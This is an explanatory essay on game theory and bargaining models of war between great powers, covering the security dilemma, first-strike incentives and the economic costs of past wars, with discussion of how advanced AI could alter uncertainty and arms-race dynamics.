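# Positive-Sum and Zero-Sum Competition Between Great Powers, and How Advanced AI Could Change It

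## Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum games between states

Great powers are states strong enough that every other state has to take account of them. They often trade with and threaten one another in the same year. Scholars of international relations have long argued over when such states can gain together, when one gains only at another's expense, and when both lose. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the argument more pressing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A government that expects a rival to build either one has to decide whether to race, bargain, share or fight, and its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do.

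Game theory is the mathematics of choices like that. A game is any situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the other players choose. Here the players are governments, treated for simplicity as if each had a single mind. Every combination of choices leads to an outcome, and a payoff is a number for how much a player values that outcome. Payoffs need not match money or territory, since a government may value a small holy city far above a large desert.

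An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and harms no one. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium even though a Pareto improvement exists, and this causes much of the trouble between states.

### What makes a game zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. That total does not have to be zero. If two players' payoffs always add up to 100, subtracting 50 from each player's payoff makes the total zero without changing either player's preferences.

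Suppose the payoffs in a zero-sum game between two states always add to 100. If state A's payoff rises from 40 to 55, state B's must fall from 60 to 45. Any change that benefits A therefore leaves B worse off by the same amount. So if there is even one pair of outcomes where both states prefer the same one, the game is not zero-sum.

Whether a game is zero-sum depends on the players' payoffs, not the resources they compete for. When two states dispute a province, every square kilometre that one side holds is a square kilometre the other does not. The game is still not zero-sum, because both governments prefer an even split agreed by treaty to the same split after a year of fighting. Conversely, if two governments each cared only about their lead over the other, they would be in a zero-sum game even while both economies doubled.

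The test can miss some common ground when chance is involved. Suppose that holding the whole province is worth 10 to either side, losing it is worth 0, and partition is worth 6 to each. The two governments rank these three outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer partition to a coin toss for the whole province, which is worth only 5 to each on average. War is also a gamble, and it destroys lives and property as well.

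In a positive-sum interaction, some available outcome leaves both sides better off than they are now. A negative-sum interaction leaves the parties with less in total than they had before. Because there is no natural way to compare one government's payoffs with another's, adding them requires a common unit, such as money or lives. One side can still gain from a negative-sum interaction. If A spends $20 billion on a war to seize an oilfield worth $30 billion, and B loses the field and suffers another $25 billion in damage, A is $10 billion richer and B is $55 billion poorer, for a combined loss of $45 billion.

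Politicians and commentators use "zero-sum" more loosely, for almost any hard rivalry. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Donald Trump's first term, objected to framing AI competition this way. A government that sees its rival's every gain as its own loss has little reason to coordinate on shared problems or to learn from that rival. The framing is also false by the strict definition if both governments want to avoid even one outcome, such as an accidental war.

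### Mixed motives

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) treated pure conflict as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination but not in other wars. He defined winning as gaining by one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary. He called games that combine conflict with mutual dependence "mixed-motive" games. Schelling later recalled talking to John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister. Until he read the book, Strachey had thought that conflict and common interest could coexist only as separate things.

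Schelling illustrated the difference with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who ride separate trains and must each decide, without communicating, whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, their interests coincide completely. In a third version, both win only by meeting, but Holmes gets more at one station and Moriarty more at another, so they need each other but disagree about where to meet. Most dealings between states resemble this third version.

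If two states share a gas field under their border, neither earns anything from it until it is developed. Developing it jointly would earn them a total of 100 a year, and better engineering could raise that to 120. Both states have an interest in increasing the total, but they conflict over how to divide it, since each extra unit for one is a unit less for the other. Schelling called these the "efficiency" and "distributional" sides of bargaining.

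Competition over how to divide a gain can destroy the gain. Any split that gives both states something is better for both than no deal, and each knows that the other would accept a smaller share rather than walk away. A government can therefore gain by committing itself to a minimum share. If A's parliament passes a law forbidding any share below 70, B's best reply is to accept 30. But if B's parliament has already passed the same law, the two demands add to 140 and the gas stays in the ground. Schelling described the same accident between bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each before the other's letter arrives. When the alternative to a deal is war, scholars use the term "bargaining range" for the peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Governments bargaining within that range can overreach in the same way.

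Threats and promises make sense only when the two sides' interests partly conflict and partly overlap. Schelling pointed out that they are useless in a zero-sum game, because anything that helps one side must hurt the other, which can refuse to go along. A threat of war deters an enemy only because both sides would rather avoid the war.

### Four games that states play

Much of the theory uses games with two players and two choices. "Cooperate" can stand for keeping an arms limit, opening a market or backing down, and "defect" can stand for arming, cheating or pressing on. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

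| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor invites each to confess and betray the other. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true of B, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, giving each of them 3, but neither can bring it about alone, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

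Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives a real example of a government reasoning this way. In 1903 the British army assessed in a memorandum whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum's author recommended building. As Jervis noted, he never mentioned that neither side might build, although his own account of the costs implies that this was better than both building.

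Limits on autonomous weapons can have the same structure. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a defence minister must choose between a verifiable limit and rapid deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The paper tested 15 AI models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios covering six types of game. Overall, the models failed to make the choice with the best combined result 39% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus made that choice in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Newer models have replaced both, but a government that asked an AI system for advice on such a decision could have got opposite answers depending on which one it asked.

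| Coordination game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together or chase hares alone. Neither state gains by betraying a partner that cooperates, since it would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because a state that expects the other to defect does best to defect as well. Each state's choice therefore depends on how confident it is that the other will cooperate. With these numbers, A should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that B will cooperate is above two thirds.

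Jervis's example is disarmament between states that would all prefer a disarmed world but dread being the only one without weapons. How confident each state must be that the others will disarm depends on how bad it would be to disarm alone. If the payoff for disarming alone rises from 0 to 1, the chance of the other state disarming that A needs falls from two thirds to one half. The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about how bad it would be to fall behind. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

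| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The table differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that mutual defection is now a disaster. A state does best to back down if it is sure its rival will stand firm, because 0 is better than −10, and to stand firm if it is sure its rival will back down. With these payoffs, A does better by standing firm if it thinks the chance of B backing down is above five in six, so two overconfident governments can both stand firm and bring about the disaster.

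Nuclear confrontations are the usual example, but the shared disaster can also be the loss of something good. Jervis pointed to the French president Charles de Gaulle, who threatened to break up the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, unless his partners gave way. They valued the market too much to call his bluff. The large gains from cooperation gave him leverage, which is a reason not to assume that larger shared gains always make relations calmer.

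| Deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In Deadlock, each side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Even a well-designed treaty can't help, because cooperation offers no joint gain. One government with such preferences is enough to block a deal. From outside, Deadlock can look just like a prisoner's dilemma. In May 1955, American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, and then the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States had not favoured an agreement at the time, although mistrust had been the natural explanation for the failure.

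Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts they are used to explain. Building on this warning, Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advised analysts who see a conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why two states failed to act on a shared interest. This advice is good but easy to forget, because every government in an arms race has reason to say publicly that it would stop if the other side did.

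Mistaking one game for another can lead a state to the wrong policy. In a coordination game, reassurance may be enough for cooperation. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, because a rival that trusts you to cooperate still does better by defecting. In Chicken, it can backfire, because a rival that is certain you will swerve has no reason to swerve itself.

### Anarchy and repeated play

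Inside a country, a court can change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by punishing defection. If a judge fines each defector 3 points, exploiting a cooperative partner brings 2 points instead of 5, and mutual defection brings each player −2 instead of 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

No such court has authority over the great powers. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no central authority above states can enforce their agreements. The term does not imply chaos, since governments under anarchy sign treaties and mostly keep them, as Oye stressed. Something other than a court must therefore make them keep those agreements.

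One candidate is the prospect of playing again. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above every year, with no known final year. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let w be the value a government places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. If w is 0.9, the government values 10 points next year as much as 9 points today.

Keeping the agreement earns 3 every year, which is worth

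3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

Cheating earns 5 this year and 1 in every year after that, which is worth

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w ≥ 1/2. The threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if each side values the next round at least half as much as this one.

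| Value of next round (w) | Keep the agreement | Cheat now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The value of w depends on both a government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that values next year at 90% of this year, but sees only an even chance that the relationship will continue on the same terms, has a w of 0.45 and should cheat. A bigger temptation to cheat raises the w needed for cooperation. If exploiting the other side yielded 9 instead of 5, w would have to be at least three quarters. Some moves leave almost no next round. Oye's example is a surprise attack where attackers have the advantage, which changes what both sides can do afterwards, so the threat of later retaliation deters less.

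Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains, and two states that start there have no automatic way out. Cooperation can also break down if both states know which round is the last. Both would defect in that round, so neither has future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thought this was a minor worry between governments, which rarely know when their dealings will end.

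Mistakes are a more serious problem. Under permanent retaliation, one false report of cheating ends cooperation for good. A milder policy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran, but it also copes badly with error. If two tit-for-tat players make occasional mistakes, a single one sets off a long exchange of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, the same as if both chose at random. A more generous version forgives about a quarter of the other side's defections, which breaks the cycle while still leaving cheaters worse off.

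All of this assumes that each government can tell what the other has done. Oye warned that states may be unable to detect violations of an arms agreement, or may disagree about what counts as a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in this way over the terms of détente, their easing of tensions in the 1970s. Inspections help. Jervis suggested also splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and can watch how the other behaves before taking the next.

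### The security dilemma

Anarchy also causes harm even when no government wants to expand, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma.

Jervis's leading case is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid German coasts and cut off German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British position half correct. Germany's navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

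The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not know they are in it. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. A government that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will read a rival's alarm as a sign that the rival plans aggression, and will arm in response.

States that understand the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. Jervis thought the British made that error with Hitler in the 1930s, partly because of the lesson they had drawn from 1914. Wagner doubted that the dilemma, as scholars commonly define it, has all the consequences they attribute to it. Its force also varies a great deal, and states that can survive being wrong about a rival can take more chances on cooperation. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could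 wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not safely wait, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs to protect itself.

Brookings analysts warned that AI could worsen the acute security dilemma between the United States and China. As AI becomes part of weapons, they wrote, each government may take control of its country's innovation and limit transparency to gain an advantage. This secrecy would also make cooperation through repeated play harder to sustain, because neither government can respond to cheating it cannot detect.

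## Why war wastes value and why states still fight

When two states fight over who gets what, the war destroys some of what they had, so some division of the whole beforehand would have left both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated the failure to agree on such a division as the central puzzle about war. To solve it, one has to explain why the two governments did not agree on a similar outcome in advance and avoid the losses, not only why a government expected to gain by fighting.

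### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. On average, war is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50 to A, and

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 − 10 = 30 to B.

A prefers peace to war if it gets more than 50. B prefers peace if it gets more than 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. This bargaining range is 20 wide because the two sides would together lose 20 by fighting.

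More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize's value. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range has width cA + cB, so there is room for a deal as long as war costs something. Because the costs are fractions of the prize's value, the same destruction leaves a narrower range when the prize is more valuable.

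Slantchev (2014) works through some surprising consequences of the model in *Rationalist Theories of War*. Even a state that is certain to lose can bargain. If A were sure to win, war would be worth 90 to A, so B could hope to keep up to 10 by threatening to fight. At most one side can gain by overturning the status quo, because the two sides' payoffs from war add up to 80, while the shares they already hold add up to 100. If B holds only 20 today, it would rather fight than accept that, but A would rather hand over another 15 than fight.

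Fearon's result needs only three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. The prize must be divisible, and leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. A leader who preferred a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half might choose war anyway, but Fearon doubted that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler a possible exception.

### Private information and bluffing

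Overconfidence can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%, A demands at least 70 and B at least 50, which together exceed the 100 available. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved over the previous decade. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan would not dare attack.

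Two rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, but it can be hard for them to share what they know. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

Bluffing makes the problem worse. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) describes a case in which A is equally likely to be strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance. A knows which it is, but B must decide what to offer without knowing. If war again costs each side 10, a strong A will accept no less than 65, while a weak A will accept 15.

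| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | A accepts, B keeps 35 | A accepts, B keeps 35 | 35 | 0% |
| 15 | A accepts, B keeps 85 | A fights, war is worth 15 to B | 50 | 50% |

B does better with the low offer, even though it brings a 50% chance of war. B should make the generous offer only if it thinks A is more than about 71% likely to be strong. Asking A doesn't help, since a weak A would also claim to be strong.

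If state A is strong, it would like to prove it, and Jackson and Morelli see this as one reason governments test nuclear weapons in public and hold military parades. A signal is convincing only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also raises the risk of the war it was meant to prevent.

Fearon found both bluffing and concealment in the crisis of July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger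 warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

Private information cannot explain every war. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that in the usual models a fully informed government always prefers to buy off a dissatisfied rival, however much that takes. Britain did not do this in 1939. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain about what Hitler wanted and less willing to give it to him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Better information about Hitler's aims made war more likely. Powell admitted that this is a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had known everything, and nobody can test it.

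### Commitment problems and indivisible prizes

Two governments can agree about each side's odds of winning a war and still fail to make peace. This can happen because of a commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal but one would later gain by breaking it. For example, a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more. Its rival may then start a preventive war to avoid bargaining from a weaker position later.

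Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepted that indivisible prizes could cause war in principle but doubted that they often do, because governments can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war.

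Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and B cannot split the prize of 100 and have nothing else to trade. They could still hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of the whole prize and B a 40% chance. The odds are the same as in a war, but no value is lost to fighting, so the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war is worth 50 and 30. But if B loses the draw, it has a reason to fight, because accepting the result leaves it with nothing and a war is still worth 30 to it. Both governments would prefer a binding lottery to war, but no court can make the loser accept the result.

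Being first to build superintelligence may look like an indivisible prize too, since two states cannot both be first. By Powell's reasoning, that alone would not make conflict unavoidable. The leader could promise the other state a share of the benefits, but would have difficulty making that promise believable.

### First-strike advantage

Now suppose that A and B are evenly matched, except that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so attacking first is worth 65 to either of them. Each will therefore leave the other alone only if it gets at least 65 of the 100, but satisfying both would take 130.

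The range disappears when the advantage of attacking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs. That advantage is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it attacks and its chance if it is attacked, multiplied by the value of the prize. Here it is 75 − 25 = 50, and the combined costs are only 20. If the states are evenly matched and the costs stay the same, the range disappears once an attacker's chance of winning exceeds 60%.

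A war in which neither side had the advantage of surprise would be worth only 40 to each, so both would still do better with an even split. But neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon compared the two states to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell described the same problem as a sudden shift in power. A state that talks instead of attacking lets its rival strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning from 75% to 25%.

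Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage has often caused war by itself. European leaders in 1914 exaggerated the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought such an advantage was more likely to narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, so that smaller mistakes or fewer threatening moves could start a war. But a technology that made both total victory and total defeat more likely could make governments that cared mainly about survival less willing to fight.

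Surprise attacks also win battles more often than they win wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, cite Pearl Harbor and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, neither of which won the war for the attacker. In their model, a surprise attack is tempting when the attacker expects the victim to settle soon afterwards, because a short war destroys less. Peace becomes possible again once the fighting has destroyed so much that too little is left to win. This would help explain why 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side won a total military victory. If distrust alone had caused those wars, we would expect the two sides to have fought until one collapsed.

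AI could increase the advantage of striking first if it could find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that states rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that even unjustified fears of this could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon himself is sceptical that such a strike would work. In his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a nuclear state could defeat it with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering its weapons, and that the attacker couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions. If Fearon is right, the more immediate danger is that a government overestimates what its rival's AI can do.

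### Leaders who do not bear the costs

The model treats each state as a single player, but the people who decide on a war rarely bear their full share of the losses it causes. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 weighs gains and losses as the whole country would. A dictator who keeps most of the plunder has a ratio above 1, and a president who would lose office after a defeat may have one below 1.

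Suppose two equally rich countries have even odds in a war. Fighting costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 20 from the loser. Each country expects to gain 10, which is half of the 20 it might win. It expects to lose 20, which is the 10 it spends on fighting plus half of the 20 it might hand over. An unbiased leader therefore stays at peace, but a leader with a bias of 4 multiplies the gain by four, to 40, and wants to fight.

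If the other leader is unbiased, a payment can still prevent the war. The biased leader would settle for 5, which is worth 20 to that leader, and the unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid fighting. But if both leaders have a bias of 4, both want the war and no payment can satisfy both. This can happen even if both know the true odds and could make binding promises. Jackson and Morelli found that if both leaders are unbiased and can make binding promises, some payment can always prevent a war.

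Replacing biased leaders may not be in a country's interest, though. A leader known to favor war can extract larger concessions, so citizens may knowingly choose a hawk to bargain for them. This strategy fails if they misjudge how strong the other country is.

### When armed peace costs more than war

The basic model also leaves out the money that states spend on armies in peacetime to deter each other. In the first example, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If each side must spend 15 on weapons to keep the peace, only 70 of the 100 is left to divide, which is too little to give both states as much as they expect from war.

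War can look better than deterrence because the winner no longer has to arm against the loser. Powell showed that if governments care about the future almost as much as the present, and the combined burden of deterrence exceeds the cost of fighting, at least one of them prefers war. In this example, the burden is 30 and the cost of fighting is 20. Both sides would be better off disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

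President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying permanently ready to retaliate could drive the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. If so, he thought, the government would have to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

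Trade has the opposite effect because it makes peace more valuable. *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019) compares a war that ends the need to arm with an armed settlement that avoids destruction and lets the two states keep trading. If trade adds 15 to the 70 that remains after military spending, peace is worth 85 in total and war is worth 80, so there is again a narrow range of settlements that both states prefer to war. An AI race in which both governments had to spend more every year to keep pace would eliminate that range, unless AI also made peaceful trade more valuable.

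### How AI affects estimates of strength

During the Cold War, each superpower could count many of the other's missiles. AI capabilities are much harder to measure. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, notes that the important advances are in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily inspect. Even someone with access to a model may not know how well it would perform in a war. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. They also worry that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both governments could then expect to win, as in 1904.

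AI strength may also be hard to demonstrate safely. A country can test a nuclear weapon publicly and still have a working arsenal, but if it reveals a secret way into a rival's network, the rival can close it. Governments therefore have reason to hide some of the capabilities that would matter most in a war.

Rivals can also be wrong about who controls a capability. Google DeepMind, a company, built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's new model might therefore alarm Beijing even if the American government had no plans for it.

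Kreps agrees that uncertainty is the main danger, but she concludes that developing AGI faster could make the world safer. She thinks the riskiest time is the long period before AGI arrives, when everyone expects it but nobody knows how close a rival is. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Developing AGI quickly and fairly openly would leave less time for miscalculation. Once built, AGI could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and forecasts that both governments accepted would make bluffing and misunderstanding less likely. Rendall and colleagues also think that AGI might reduce misperception and help monitor arms control agreements.

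This argument depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see published test results, the amount of computing power in use and some details of each other's models. She admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides can end up at a disadvantage. Her suggestions include tracking computing power and looking for the energy use of large training runs. Those methods would show how much a rival is investing, but a government would still have to guess what the resulting system could do.

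A race also gives companies and governments reasons to be less open. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote the opposing chapter in the RAND collection, observed that AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. He attributed part of the change to competition. Less testing leaves even the developer less sure of what its system can do. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less to gain from shortening it.

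Clearer information might not always reduce the risk of war. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would find it hardest to reassure its rivals if they were certain it would soon be able to dominate them. Reassurance is easier while rivals doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them. A government that learned its rival was weeks away from a permanent advantage might have a strong reason to attack, even without miscalculating.

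## What past wars destroyed and what the winners gained

The more a war would destroy, the wider the bargaining range between the governments that might fight it. Each government also has to estimate what it would gain by winning. Economic historians can now put rough figures on what past wars destroyed. The winners' gains are harder to measure, and scholars still disagree about whether a modern state can profit from conquering another.

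### Lost output

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) combined records of wars since 1870 with economic data for 60 countries. They used the locations of 1,737 battles to separate "war sites", the countries with fighting on their own soil, from belligerents that fought only abroad and from countries that stayed out. They measured a war's intensity by the number of people killed, wounded, missing or captured, as a share of the war site's population. Then they compared each economy after the war began with its earlier trend.

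The table gives their estimates for a war of average intensity, in which casualties equal 2% of the war site's population.

| Country | Change relative to prewar trend |
|---|---|
| War site | Output almost 10% lower after four years and about 5% lower after eight; prices about 20% higher after six |
| Belligerent fighting only abroad | No clear change in output |
| Outsider whose imports from the war site equalled 3% of its GDP | Output 2% lower |
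| Outsider with no such trade and no shared border | Little change |

The typical war in the sample lasted two or three years, but a war site took about 12 years to return to its earlier trend. If output fell steadily for four years and then recovered steadily over the next eight, the total loss would be about 60% of one year's output.

Countries that won wars fought on their own soil still had falling output and rising prices, though losers did worse. Because the location of the fighting mattered so much, a great power that expects to fight on someone else's territory can expect its own economy to hold up, which gives it less reason to avoid war. The United States never appears as a war site in the dataset from Federle and colleagues, because they left out naval battles and remote islands, including Pearl Harbor.

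However, output can hold steady or even rise while people live worse, because it includes shells and soldiers' pay. Both in countries where the war was fought and in belligerents fighting abroad, military spending rose by up to 2.5% of GDP, and the armed forces grew by nearly 1% of the population.

A struggling economy might also cause a war, which would make the war look more damaging than it was. In the study's data, civil and colonial wars tended to follow slow growth and rising inflation, but wars between states did not. The estimates also barely changed without six wars between states in which short-term economic trouble seemed to matter, including the one that began when Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. If aggressors tend to pick victims that are about to grow quickly, the true losses are larger than these figures.

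### Lost trade

Glick and Taylor (2010), in *Collateral Damage*, measured another kind of loss, the fall in trade between countries at war. They applied a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features, to data on 172 countries from 1870 to 1997. They compared each pair of countries at war with the same pair at peace, so that they didn't blame war for low trade between countries that had always traded little.

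Trade between enemies fell by more than 80% during a war. It was still 42% below its peacetime level five years after the war ended, and 21% below after eight years. At a 5% discount rate, the trade lost during a war and the ten years after it is about 3.7 times the trade lost during the war alone. The world wars reduced trade between enemies even more, by 96% and 97%.

Neutral countries' trade with countries at war also fell, by about 12% on average, but by 42% in the First World War and 65% in the Second. The two governments deciding whether to fight have little reason to count these losses. The bargaining range includes only their own costs, so a war can be much worse for the world than it looks to either of them.

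To compare trade losses with deaths in the First World War, Glick and Taylor valued lives by the income people would have earned. They counted 8.6 million dead and treated each wounded soldier as half a death. By this measure, the war permanently cost Germany 8.5% of its annual output, France 8.0%, Austria-Hungary 7.5%, Britain 4.4%, and the world as a whole about 2.5%.

They estimated that lost trade might have cost at least as much. World trade was about 30% lower during the war than in 1913. To convert that into lost income, they used an earlier estimate that income per person rises by about 2% when trade grows by one percentage point of GDP. Other economists have disputed that number, and halving it would halve the estimated cost of lost trade. The number also comes from lasting differences in how much countries trade, and a few years of interrupted trade may do less harm than never having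 traded much. The evidence that war destroys trade is much stronger than the evidence on how much income is lost as a result.

### Angell and the First World War

Four years before the First World War, the British journalist Norman Angell published *The Great Illusion*, which argued that conquest could no longer make a trading nation richer. He asked readers to imagine a German army looting the Bank of England. German merchants relied on credit from London, so the panic that followed would ruin many of them, and Germany would lose more than the gold was worth. Angell argued that annexing land would not help either, because when Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, its residents kept their farms and factories, and the average German was no richer. He also noted that investors paid more for the bonds of small, weak Belgium than for those of powerful Germany.

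Angell's argument worked less well when the victor demanded cash. After the war of 1870–71, Germany charged France 5 billion francs, about a quarter of France's annual GDP. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) notes that France paid in full and ahead of schedule. Angell replied that the money had done Germany little good, since its economy slumped in 1873. This reply is weak because Germany might have slumped anyway, and would then have had 5 billion francs less.

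The winners of the First World War did not collect all the reparations they demanded. In 1921 the Allies set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks, though most experts took only 50 billion of that seriously. Germany then defaulted. It also borrowed more from abroad than it repaid, so more money flowed into Germany than out. France lost 8% of its annual output through its dead and wounded alone, and never received the payments it expected.

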